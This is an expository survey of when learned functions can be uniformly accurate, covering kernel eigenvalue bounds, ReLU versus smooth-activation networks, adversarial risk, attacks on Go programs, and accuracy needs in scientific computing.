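Let the target class consist of all functions with norm at most 1, and let Λ(n) = μₙ₊₁ + μₙ₊₂ + … be the sum of all eigenvalues after the first n. *The L^∞ Learnability of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Chen, Long and Wu, 2023) shows that uniform learnability depends on Λ(n). No method can guarantee a uniform error below about √Λ(n) from n noiseless samples, wherever it takes them.

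The proof resembles the bump argument. Among functions in the class that are zero at all n sample points, the largest possible value at another input x equals the distance, in the norm of the space, from k(x, ·) to the nearest weighted sum of k(x₁, ·), …, k(xₙ, ·). The mean square of this distance over all x is at least Λ(n), because n functions can account for at most the n largest eigenvalues. So some function f in the class is zero at every sample point but reaches √Λ(n) at some x. Like the upright and inverted pyramids, f and −f have the same samples, so no method can tell them apart, which gives the bound.

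The average (L^2) error depends on a single eigenvalue rather than on the tail sum. If the learner could measure the first n coefficients aⱼ directly, its worst L^2 error would be √μₙ₊₁. When k(x, x) is at most 1 for every x, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so μₙ₊₁ is at most 1/(n + 1). The L^2 error is then below 1/√n for any number of variables. The tail sum has no such general bound and can shrink extremely slowly. If μⱼ falls like j^(−1−β), the L^2 error falls like n^(−(1+β)/2) and the lower bound on the uniform error falls like n^(−β/2). When β is close to zero, uniform learning takes a very large number of samples, but the L^2 error still falls slightly faster than n^(−1/2).

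Chen and colleagues apply this to a simple kind of network, with inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions and one infinitely wide hidden layer. The hidden weights are random and stay fixed, so targets differ only in their output weights, and the norm limits how large these can be. The result depends on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted input. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid or SiLU, which is x·eˣ/(1 + eˣ), Λ(m) is at most of order 1/m. The learner selects the function of norm at most 1 with the smallest squared loss on the samples. Ignoring logarithms, its uniform error is at most of order

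√(d/m) + √m · (n^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2))

for every m. The first term covers the eigenfunctions after the first m. The second covers errors in estimating the others, and its n^(−1/4) part comes from noise. The best choice of m gives d^(1/4)·n^(−1/8). Without noise, the same formula gives d^(1/4)·n^(−1/4).

For ReLU, the later version of this work, *A duality framework for analyzing random feature and two-layer neural networks* (Chen, Long and Wu, 2025), gives a lower bound that falls only like n^(−3/(2(d−1))), even without noise. With 100 input variables (d = 100), halving this bound takes about 7 × 10^19 times as many samples, whereas halving the upper bound for smooth activations takes 16 times as many. With ten input variables, the factors are 64 and 16, so the difference is very large only in high dimensions.

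A polynomial number of samples can still be very large. Ignoring constants, the bounds for smooth activations and ten inputs give 100,000 samples for uniform accuracy 0.1 if the samples are exact, and ten billion if they are noisy. Chen and colleagues did not try to find the best possible rate, so the number actually needed may be much lower.

A smooth kernel does not guarantee the same result as a smooth activation. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/h²), Chen and colleagues prove that no bound of the form d^a/m^b holds for Λ(m) in all dimensions. With h² = 2 and 100 inputs, their lower bound implies that a uniform error below 0.13 requires more than 176,000 exact samples, and an error below 0.02 requires more than 96 million. For a fixed accuracy, the number of samples required is polynomial in d, but the power of d increases as the accuracy improves.

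A learner can reach the lower bound without minimising the largest error in training. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared loss plus a penalty on the norm. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the method selects the function of smallest norm that fits all the samples. Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that, without noise, this function achieves the best possible uniform rate of n^(−β/2), up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes random samples and eigenfunctions with a common upper bound. With noise, the lower bound is n^(−β/(2β+2)), and the general guarantee for kernel ridge regression is slower. For β = 1, the exponent is 1/4 in the lower bound and about 1/6 in the guarantee. For periodic functions of one variable, sampled at equally spaced points, they close this gap by using a smoother kernel where necessary.

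### Choosing where to sample

The lower bound √Λ(n) holds even for a learner that can measure any n linear quantities, such as Fourier coefficients or averages over regions. Sample values are a more limited kind of information, but Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues (2023) show in *Sampling Recovery in L2 and Other Norms* that for many kernels they are not much less useful. They assume that the mean of |e₁(x)|², …, |eₙ(x)|² is at most some constant B for every x and n, as it is for sine and cosine waves. A linear method using cn suitably chosen sample points, where c is the same for all kernels, then has a uniform error of at most a constant times √(B·Λ(n)). The method multiplies each sample value by a fixed function and adds the results. Up to constants, neither a nonlinear method nor a different kind of linear measurement can improve on it. Uniform approximation of periodic functions from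 sample values is therefore subject to the curse of dimensionality exactly when approximation from general linear measurements is, although the corresponding statement for L² error is false.

The proof shows that good points exist but not how to find them. Random points are a practical alternative. In *A note on sampling recovery of multivariate functions in the uniform norm*, Pozharska and Ullrich (2021) draw them from a distribution adapted to the kernel and fit the first m eigenfunctions by weighted least squares. With high probability, a single set of about m log m points works for every function in the class. The method requires choosing the sample points, which is possible for someone running a simulation at chosen inputs but not for a hospital learning from past patients.

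These results turn questions about samples into questions about eigenvalues, and asymptotic rates can still mislead. Consider periodic functions with mixed smoothness s, which remain well behaved after s differentiations in every variable, so d·s in total. The best uniform error from n exact values is of order

n^(−s+1/2) · (log n)^((d−1)s).

The power of n does not depend on d, but the exponent of the logarithm grows with d, so the curse of dimensionality can still appear. For s = 2 and three variables, the expression is 0.00004 at a million samples, ignoring constants. For ten variables and the same s, the logarithm has exponent 18, and the expression falls below 1 only at about 10^20 samples. Pozharska and Ullrich therefore also prove bounds with explicit constants and without this large power of the logarithm, but these require s to exceed (1 + log₂ d)/2, or about 2.2 for ten variables.

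A user may not know a suitable kernel but may have n functions whose weighted sums should approximate the target well. In their work on sampling projections, Krieg and colleagues prove that for any n bounded functions there are 2n sample points at which ordinary least squares gives a uniform error of at most 60√n times the smallest error any weighted sum of the functions can achieve. For 100 functions the factor is 600, so the guarantee is useful only if some weighted sum approximates the target extremely well. Most of these theorems are new, and Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, remark that many fundamental insights into optimal sampling are recent.

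### Why least-squares ReLU networks miss the faster rate

Stone's theorem shows that, for smooth targets, a suitable learner can achieve a uniform error almost as small as the average error. But the lower bound by Ding and colleagues shows that ReLU networks trained by least squares can fail to achieve this. For a target with ten bounded derivatives in ten variables, Stone's uniform rate at a million samples is 0.024, compared with 0.28 for these networks.

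The upper estimate for the networks, n^(−1/(d+2)), is Stone's uniform rate for s = 1 without the logarithm, so in the uniform norm the networks do about as well as a learner given only a bound on the target's slope. A rough calculation suggests why. A bump of height h and moderate slope covers about n·h^d samples. Adding it to the network lowers the training loss if the noise at those samples averages more than about h. Because the bump can go in many positions, the noise averages as much as √(log n / (n·h^d)) at some of them. Setting this equal to h gives a bump of height (log n / n)^(1/(d+2)). A learner restricted to smoother functions cannot fit the noise this closely.

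The theorem covers networks whose depth and width grow with n. These networks can also reach the optimal L^2 rate if the number of bounded derivatives is at least 2 and at most d(d − 2)/6, where d is the number of inputs. This is possible only when d is at least 5. A good average score would then not reveal the slower uniform rate.

One remedy is to change the training method. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a small distance of each training input. Imaizumi (2023) found in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* that the ordinary version does not converge to the target, but that a corrected version achieves the optimal uniform rate. Ding and colleagues point out that this guarantee requires a preliminary estimate that already converges uniformly.

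### Networks with smooth activations

Ding and colleagues instead replace ReLU with a smooth activation such as SiLU. Their target class consists of functions built up in stages from simpler functions. Each component has t inputs and smoothness b, and γ is the smallest value of b/t among them. For bounded noise, the expected uniform error is at most of order

n^(−0.99γ/(2γ+2)),

up to logarithms. Any number below 1 can replace 0.99. The total number of variables does not appear in the exponent. Suppose that a function of ten variables combines them two at a time, through components with smoothness 4. Then γ is 2, and halving the bound takes about eight times as many samples. Halving the ReLU lower bound for ten variables takes 2,048 times as many. The learner does not have to know how the components fit together.

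If the target has no such structure, γ is its smoothness divided by d. For a target with ten derivatives in ten variables, the exponent is about 0.25, which is below Stone's 0.33 but well above the 0.09 in the ReLU lower bound.

Besides a smooth activation, the theorem requires the learner to use networks whose derivatives of every order m are at most (A·m)^m for some constant A, and it assumes that the best approximation to the target satisfies the same limit. Ordinary training does not enforce this limit. To support the assumption, Ding and colleagues construct networks that approximate smooth targets well and satisfy a limit of this kind, but only outside a region of arbitrarily small volume. This exception matters for a uniform guarantee because a large error could lie in that region.

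They also compared the networks in a simulation with eight inputs, drawn uniformly from the cube. The target was

cos(2πx₁) + 1/(1 + e^(−x₂−x₃)) + 1/(1 + x₄ + x₅)³ + 1/(x₆ + e^(x₇x₈)).

They added heavy-tailed noise from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled by a function of the inputs. To limit the influence of outliers, they trained with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for errors above a threshold. All networks had depth 4 and width 4, so a plain one had only about 100 weights. One of the SiLU networks was residual, meaning that each block adds its output to its input. Ding and colleagues repeated each setting 100 times and fitted a power law n^(−b) to the errors at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 samples. The results for a threshold of 1 were:

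| Network | L^2 error, 512 → 2,048 samples | Largest error, 512 → 2,048 samples | Fitted b, L^2 | Fitted b, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 → 0.35 | 2.22 → 1.63 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| SiLU, plain | 0.72 → 0.29 | 1.93 → 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| SiLU, residual | 0.61 → 0.24 | 2.15 → 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

If these power laws continued, halving the largest error would take about 23 times as many samples for the ReLU network and about four times as many for the residual SiLU network. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the activation because it did not include a residual ReLU network. Most of the improvement came with the residual connections. The plain SiLU network's exponent for the largest error was only 0.06 above the ReLU network's, and each exponent has a standard error of about 0.04. With lighter-tailed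 noise (four degrees of freedom), the exponents were 0.24 for the ReLU network, 0.35 for the plain SiLU network and 0.50 for the residual SiLU network, which suggests a somewhat larger effect of the activation.

The fitted exponents are also unlikely to be long-run rates. In noisy regression, an L^2 error cannot keep falling faster than n^(−1/2), but the errors of all three networks fell faster than that between 512 and 2,048 samples. None of the networks was uniformly accurate. The target ranges from about −0.2 to 3.9, so even the smallest of their largest errors, 1.11, is more than a quarter of that range. The true maxima may be higher, because Ding and colleagues checked only 10,000 random points, which in eight dimensions is about as dense as a grid with three points along each axis.

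A second experiment used about 1.84 million observations to predict how ozone levels across the United States would respond to warming. A residual SiLU network produced a smoother map than a ReLU network, with neighbouring cells differing by an average of 0.056 parts per billion rather than 0.081. These differences measure how smooth the predictions are, not how accurate, because the true response is unknown.

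### What a user has to know about the target

The positive results are consistent with the lower bound for ReLU networks by Berner and colleagues because the target classes differ. Berner's class contains steep, isolated bumps, so every learner fails on some target. Stone's class limits the derivatives, so a narrow bump must also be low. The lower bound by Ding and colleagues also concerns smooth targets, but there the difficulty comes from the networks the learner fits.

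These guarantees depend on limits on the target's derivatives or norm, and a smooth activation provides such limits only if the network's weights are also bounded. For large w, the function SiLU(w·x)/w differs from max(0, x) by at most 0.28/w, so a SiLU network with large weights can imitate a ReLU network, including its bumps.

To get a guarantee from one of these theorems, a user needs actual values for such limits. For kernel methods without noise, the error bound is proportional to the target's norm. At the rate n^(−1/4), a target with norm 50 instead of 1 requires about six million times as many samples for the same accuracy. The norm can be large even for simple functions. In a space with mixed smoothness, the norm of a product of ten identical factors, one for each variable, is typically the tenth power of a single factor's norm.

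Like a bound on steepness, these limits must come from prior knowledge about the target, because held-out data would almost never reveal an extra narrow bump. An engineer who knows the equation for heat flow in a part and the range of its material properties may be able to calculate how sharply the temperature can vary. Someone who copies an unknown network by querying it usually doesn't know any comparable limit.

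## Security: inputs chosen by an attacker

Suppose a phone's face-recognition lock accepts one random stranger in a million. This rate is an average over people who show the camera their own face, so it describes the risk from a stranger who happens to find the phone. An attacker can instead show the camera a photograph, a mask or an altered image on a screen. If the attacker can test a thousand images per second against a copy of the lock, even a random search with the same success rate finds an accepted image in about 17 minutes on average. The attacker then needs only one attempt on the real phone, so a limit on failed attempts does not help. Security against this attacker depends on how hard an accepted image is to find, which the average over ordinary faces does not measure.

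Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an attacker who finds one error can repeat it. The error rate on the attacker's inputs can then reach 100%, however low it was in testing. Uniform accuracy would prevent this, but achieving it can take an impractical number of samples. Most research on attacks therefore studies a weaker requirement.

### Adversarial risk

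An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial risk measures how exposed a learned function h is to such changes:

adversarial risk of h = mean over (x, y) of the largest loss(h(x′), y) with x′ within distance r of x.

The pair (x, y) comes from the usual distribution D, and the attacker then moves x by at most a distance r. Distance often means the largest change in any coordinate, such as the brightness of a pixel. Adversarial risk is the worst-case loss within distance r of x, averaged over pairs drawn from D. When r = 0, it equals the expected loss.

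Adversarial risk can be small even when the uniform error is as large as possible. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always "no", and h is wrong only on an interval of length one millionth near the middle, like the spike described earlier. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.001 succeeds only if the original input lies within 0.001 of the interval, so the adversarial risk is about 0.002. That is about 2,000 times the expected loss but still small.

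An expected loss of zero does not guarantee a small adversarial risk either. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, with the label "no" from 0 to 0.4 and "yes" from 0.6 to 1. A classifier that switches to "yes" at 0.401 makes no errors. But an attacker who can move inputs by 0.09 can push every "no" input above 0.311 across the threshold, which gives an adversarial risk of 11%. If the classifier switches at 0.5 instead, the risk is zero.

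Increasing r does not turn adversarial risk into uniform error, because the attacked input keeps the label of the original. If the attacker in the last example can move inputs anywhere, even a perfect classifier has an adversarial risk of 1. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, note that the best predictors against such an attacker give the same answer for every input. The definition therefore makes sense only if moving an input by up to r cannot change its correct answer.

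Just as the largest loss at any input equals the largest expected loss under any distribution, adversarial risk equals the largest expected loss under a limited set of distributions. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, prove this for continuous losses and functions. The set contains the distributions that one can obtain from D by moving inputs by at most r without changing their labels. They also show that

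expected loss ≤ adversarial risk ≤ expected loss + L·K·r,

where K is the Lipschitz constant of h and L limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. For the absolute error, L is 1. If K is 1 and the average error is 0.001, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can raise the average error to at most 0.011, whatever the number of variables, whereas the earlier bound on the uniform error weakened quickly as their number grew. The inequality does not apply to the zero-one loss, which jumps.

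### How many samples a small adversarial risk takes

Uniform accuracy requires the learner to find out what the target does in every part of the input space. Adversarial risk requires less information because, by definition, the correct answer near each training input is that input's label. The learner still has to find a function that keeps giving the correct answer when an attacker moves a new input.

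*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave the first well-known example of a problem where robustness to an attacker takes more training data than ordinary accuracy. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = y·θ + noise. The unknown vector θ has d coordinates of size about 1, and the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). A single training sample (x, y) is enough for an ordinary error below 1% if the learner computes w = y·x and classifies each new input by the sign of its dot product with w.

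For example, let d be 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ be 5. For a new input with label +1, w·x has mean 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so an error is very unlikely. Each coordinate of w is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the sum. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by shifting each coordinate of x in the direction opposite to the sign of the matching coordinate of w. Shifts of 0.5 lower the sum by about 20,000, and nearly every answer becomes wrong. If the learner instead averages y·x over 25 samples, the noise in w falls to a fifth, and the same attack lowers the sum by about 5,800. The classifier then still labels practically every input correctly.

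In general, the noise in w has to shrink to about the size of the signal, which takes on the order of σ², or √d, samples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method needs at least on the order of r²·√d/log d samples. With fewer, the attacker can shift the two classes so that no method that estimates θ only from the samples can reliably tell them apart. The error is then close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

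The number of extra training samples needed to resist attack depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, with a slight preference that depends on the label. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any shift below 1, so one sample is again enough. This may explain why, in 2018, the best networks kept about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of digits. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, a network with 87% ordinary accuracy had only 47% under attack, although it classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack.

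The additional samples do not need labels. A classifier errs somewhere near x only if it errs at x itself or if its answer changes nearby, and checking for a change requires no label. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses this to show that, in the Gaussian model, enough unlabelled inputs make learning against an attacker almost as easy as ordinary learning.

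A proper learner always returns a function from the target class. In ordinary yes/no learning, this restriction does not prevent a guarantee that holds under every distribution, as long as the VC dimension is finite. Montasser and colleagues found that, against an attacker, the restriction can make such a guarantee impossible even if the VC dimension is 1.

An example with 300 inputs that lie far apart shows why. Every function in the class outputs "yes" except at 100 isolated points, its flaws, each next to a different one of the 300 inputs. The class has one function for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two functions share a flaw. Suppose the data come from 200 of the inputs, all labelled "yes", and the learner isn't told which 200. The function whose flaws lie next to the other 100 inputs has zero adversarial risk. But 100 samples include at most half of the 200 inputs. Whichever function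 the learner returns from the class, on average at least 50 of its flaws lie next to the 200 inputs, which gives an average adversarial risk of at least 25%. Larger versions of the construction give the same bound for any number of samples, and Montasser and colleagues combine them all into one class.

An improper learner, which may return functions outside the class, can answer "yes" everywhere. Montasser and colleagues prove that improper learning always works if the VC dimension V is finite, whatever changes the attacker may make. Their method trains many functions on small subsets of the samples and takes a majority vote. If some function in the class has zero adversarial risk, reaching a risk of ε takes at most on the order of V·V*/ε samples, ignoring logarithms. Here V* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and functions. It is proportional to V for linear classifiers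 but can be almost 2^(V+1) for other classes. For V = 20, the product V·V* is a few hundred for linear classifiers and up to about 42 million for other classes.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bound the difference between adversarial risk on the training data and on new data. Their bounds cover deep networks and attacks such as rotating an image. They replace the infinitely many changes an attacker could make with a finite list that comes close to all of them. The length of this list can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the attacker can act, but for many kinds of model it affects the bound only through the square root of its logarithm. The number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of those dimensions.

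Smooth targets in many variables still require many samples. Liu and colleagues prove that, for targets with smoothness α in d variables, the adversarial risk of suitable ReLU networks approaches the best possible value at a rate of n^(−α/(2d+3α)), plus a term that depends on r. With ten variables, halving the first term takes about 8 million times as many samples when α = 1 and 32 times as many when α = 10.

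Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, ask whether proper learners can succeed under a weaker requirement. One existing proposal counts an input as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of the possible changes cause an error. They show that this does not help, because for every ρ below 1 there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn. If the loss instead rises gradually with the fraction of harmful changes, minimising it on the training data works for every class of finite VC dimension, with nearly the usual number of samples. This loss suits random disturbances, such as dirt on a camera lens, but offers less protection against an attacker, who may find a harmful change even if only one in a million is harmful.

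### Why rare errors can lie close to most inputs

In the one-dimensional example, the attacker could reach the error from only 0.2% of inputs. With many variables, an attacker can reach an equally rare error from nearly all inputs. Suppose a classifier on the earlier cube with 20 input variables is wrong exactly when every variable lies between 0.25 and 0.75. It is then wrong on just under one input in a million. Yet an attacker who can change each variable by up to 0.25 can move any input into this region. If the limit is 0.2, the attacker can succeed from 12% of inputs.

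The general principle is called concentration of measure. Suppose the inputs have d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If a set of errors has probability Φ(−a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the inputs within Euclidean distance t of it have probability at least Φ(t − a). For errors with probability one in a million, a is 4.75, so at least half of all inputs lie within distance 4.75 of an error, and at least 99% within 7.1. These distances do not depend on d, while the typical length of an input is √d. With 10,000 coordinates the typical length is 100, so a change of less than 5% of that length can turn at least half of all inputs into errors.

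Under these assumptions, a learner's error rate must be at most about 10^(−13) to keep all but 1% of inputs more than 5 units away from any error. Guaranteeing this with the usual bounds would take at least trillions of samples.

This conclusion depends on the distribution. Real images may form separate clusters, or vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If normally distributed inputs vary in only 20 directions, their typical length is about 4.5, and a change of 4.75 is no longer small. The conclusion also depends on how distance is measured. If the errors are the inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 4.75, an attacker who can change each coordinate by only 0.1 can rarely reach them. If the errors have probability zero, the inequality gives no bound.

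The same inequality applies to the classes themselves. If half of all normally distributed inputs show cats, 99% of inputs lie within 2.4 units of a cat, so even a perfect classifier has to change its answer over short distances. Schmidt and colleagues make the related objection that a theorem limiting the robustness of every classifier would also limit human vision, yet people easily recognise many of the altered images that fool a program. They attribute the weakness of 2018 image classifiers mainly to a lack of training data, since those classifiers withstood attacks on their training images.

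### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A Go program that plays very well on average can still lose almost every game to an opponent trained to beat it. The program KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when it examined 10 million positions per move. But the opponents lost to human amateurs, so they were exploiting specific weaknesses rather than playing well. The attack also worked against other leading programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

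*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences by training new opponents against each. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. In the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. In the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, a different type of network. *Beyond the Board*, a research summary by the non-profit FAR.AI, gives one more figure, for the December 2023 network with a deeper search.

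| Program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a specially trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

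The defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on. KataGo no longer lost to the original opponent, and the program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers. But new opponents still beat it, mostly with variations that people find no harder to answer than the original. Training these opponents also took fairly little computation, and the one in the table used about 26% of the defender's. Searching more deeply helped the defender in several cases. Another opponent won 81% of games against the same defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

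KataGo's ordinary strength is still well above that of the best human players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, winning by 4.5 points with a two-stone handicap in his favor (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Two days later he also won the deciding game (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). A handicap match measures ordinary strength and does not test the known weakness. The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the latest networks remain vulnerable.

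The opponent can play any legal move and lead the game into positions that rarely occur otherwise. Adversarial risk as defined above does not describe this case well, because it covers only small changes to a typical input. A defender also does not need uniform accuracy over all of the roughly 10^172 positions. Tseng and colleagues use more modest criteria. For example, the program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and an opponent that beats it should take a lot of compute to train.

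### Declining to answer

A classifier that may decline to answer can be protected even against inputs that do not resemble the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues study a learner that receives n labelled training examples and then a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. The attacker can choose the test inputs with full knowledge of the trained classifier, and the learner then decides which ones to reject.

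Their method looks for another function in the target class that agrees with the classifier on the training inputs but disagrees on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two differ, then repeats the search. In the earlier alarm example, the learner wrongly kept sensor 20 as a trigger because no training example showed that sensor on by itself. The rule without sensor 20 fits the training data equally well. If an attacker sends many readings with only sensor 20 on, the two rules disagree on all of them, so the learner rejects those readings.

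For a class of VC dimension V and n training examples, the rejection rate on ordinary inputs plus the error rate on the test inputs is at most of order √(V/n), ignoring logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order when the test inputs may come from any distribution. Without an attacker, the error rate would be of order V/n. For the alarm, where V is 20, a million examples give about 0.0045 with an attacker and 0.00002 without one.

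The guarantee limits how many ordinary inputs the method rejects, but the method may reject all of an attacker's inputs. The method suits a service that checks uploaded images once a day and can pass rejected ones to a person, but not the phone lock, which must decide immediately and where one false acceptance lets an attacker in. Even in a batch of a million, the bound would permit about 4,500 errors. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where the training data underrepresent some groups of people, because the rejections would then fall mainly on those groups.

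Requiring zero errors would take far more examples. According to a 1990 result they cite, a learner that must make no errors and reject few inputs needs exponentially many examples even to learn rectangles under a uniform distribution.

### Copying a model through queries

The number of queries needed for uniform accuracy also limits attackers. Someone who wants to copy a network may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, but not the weights. The lower bound by Berner and colleagues applies to such attempts. At a thousand queries per second, the 30 billion queries required for the very flat networks with 15 inputs would take almost a year, and the 7 × 10^15 required for the moderately steep ones would take more than 200,000 years.

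The bound gives the owner weak protection because it concerns only the hardest network of a given size, and a copier who wants a useful product will usually be satisfied with a small average error. An attacker also doesn't need an exact copy to find weaknesses. For example, the opponents that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo also beat programs they had never played.

The same limit affects a buyer who wants to check a model from an untrusted supplier. The buyer cannot use queries alone to rule out that the supplier has hidden a narrow region of wrong outputs in the model.

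### When a defender needs uniform accuracy

A defender can often specify the set of inputs an attacker can produce, and then needs accuracy only on that set. If someone can alter a road sign only with small stickers, the set is signs with such stickers. But the set has to match the real attack. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of explicit images online in which the senders used obvious distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture. A guarantee against tiny changes in every pixel would not have covered these. Rotating an image slightly can change some pixels completely, as Mustafa and colleagues point out, so a set of allowed rotations describes that attack better than a limit on the distance between pixel values.

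The guarantee needed also depends on whether one of the possible answers is safe. The phone lock must be guaranteed to accept only images of its owner, but it can occasionally reject the owner, who can type a passcode instead. The designer can therefore make the lock refuse anything unfamiliar. The guarantee must still cover every image an attacker might show, but it doesn't have to cover every image of the owner.

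Uniform accuracy is the right requirement when an attacker can submit any input, the system has no safe default answer, and even a small region of errors is worth exploiting. Suppose an automated exchange uses a learned approximation of a pricing formula and lets anyone trade any quantity. If a price is off by more than the trading fee, a trader can profit, and can repeat the trade until someone notices. The exchange therefore needs uniform accuracy ε, with ε equal to the fee, over all the trades it permits. It can make this easier by permitting fewer kinds of trade, obtaining a formal certificate for the trained model, or computing the formula directly.

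## Scientific computing: when the largest error matters

Scientists use learned functions as fast substitutes for slow simulations and as approximate solutions of equations. Berner and colleagues list the numerical solution of partial differential equations, which relate a function's rates of change in several variables, among the tasks that call for uniform accuracy. But the accuracy scientists need depends on how they use the learned function. A small average error is enough for many uses, and for some even uniform accuracy is too weak.

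### Averages

Suppose an engineer replaces an expensive simulation u with a learned function h to estimate the mean of u over uncertain operating conditions. The estimate is off by at most the average absolute error, because

|mean of h − mean of u| = |mean of (h − u)| ≤ mean of |h − u|.

The network with an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19 would therefore give the mean to within 0.0028. The mean over a part of the input space with probability q is off by at most the average error divided by q, which is 0.028 when q is 0.1.

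Small average errors are enough to make treatment recommendations nearly optimal on average, although Ding and colleagues list individual treatment recommendations among the uses that need uniform guarantees. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of two treatments for each patient x, with errors e₁(x) and e₂(x), and a doctor chooses the treatment with the larger prediction. Patient x then loses at most |e₁(x)| + |e₂(x)| in benefit compared with the better treatment, so the average lost benefit is at most the sum of the two average absolute errors. Uniform accuracy is necessary only to guarantee that every patient receives a nearly optimal treatment.

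Another of their examples comes from particle physics, where researchers look for collisions that produce two Higgs bosons. Other processes, known as the background, produce similar events, and physicists have to know how many to expect before they can recognise an excess. They can start from a large set of comparable events that contains practically no Higgs pairs, and weight each event so that the set resembles the background. The correct weight at x is the density ratio, which measures how much more common events like x are in the background than in the comparison set. A classifier can estimate it. If p(x) is the probability that an event at x comes from the background rather than the comparison set, when both are equally large, then the density ratio is

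r(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

Ding and colleagues prove a uniform error bound for smooth-activation networks that learn such probabilities, and present this search as an application. Dividing p by 1 − p can magnify the classifier's error. If p is too high by 0.001, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.004 where p is 0.5, but from 99 to 110 where p is 0.99. A uniform bound on p is therefore useful only where p stays well below 1.

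A small average error in the ratio would be enough to estimate the expected count in one large region. But physicists look at small regions where Higgs pairs would be concentrated, and a uniform bound covers all such regions. The estimate must be very accurate. If a region should contain 10,000 background events, chance alone changes the count by about 100. An estimate that is 10% too low would make the background alone look like an excess of 1,000 events, ten times the chance variation.

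### Derivatives and repeated steps

An approximation can be uniformly accurate and still have inaccurate derivatives. If h(x) = u(x) + 0.001·sin(1000x) approximates u, the largest error is 0.001, but the slope of h is off by as much as 1. In chemistry, the forces on atoms are the negative slopes of an energy function, so a guarantee for the forces has to limit the error in the slopes.

A learned force field predicts these forces from the positions of the atoms. A simulation uses them to move the atoms forward by a very short time, often about a femtosecond, and then repeats the calculation from the new positions. One nanosecond takes a million steps. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the exact step multiplies the distance between two states by at most K. After T steps, the total error is at most

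ε · (K^T − 1) / (K − 1).

If K is 0.9, this never exceeds 10ε. If K is 1.1, it reaches about 138,000ε after 100 steps.

Here ε has to cover the states that the simulation visits. Developers usually measure the average force error on configurations from a more accurate reference calculation, but the learned simulation may drift to configurations that the reference never reached. Suppose a simulation enters a badly predicted configuration once in a million steps on average, and the atoms fly apart each time. Only 37% of million-step runs then finish. If the force error in these configurations is 100 times the typical error, they raise the average force error by just 0.01%. A force field without this defect could have the same average error and finish every run. Long test simulations can distinguish the two force fields much better than the average force error can.

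The simulation needs accurate forces only in configurations that occur at the simulated temperature. Elsewhere, the forces only have to push the atoms back toward those configurations, so uniform accuracy over all arrangements of atoms is unnecessary. Chemists also often want only an average over the whole run, such as how fast ions move through a battery material. Small force errors can change every atom's path and still leave such an average almost unchanged.

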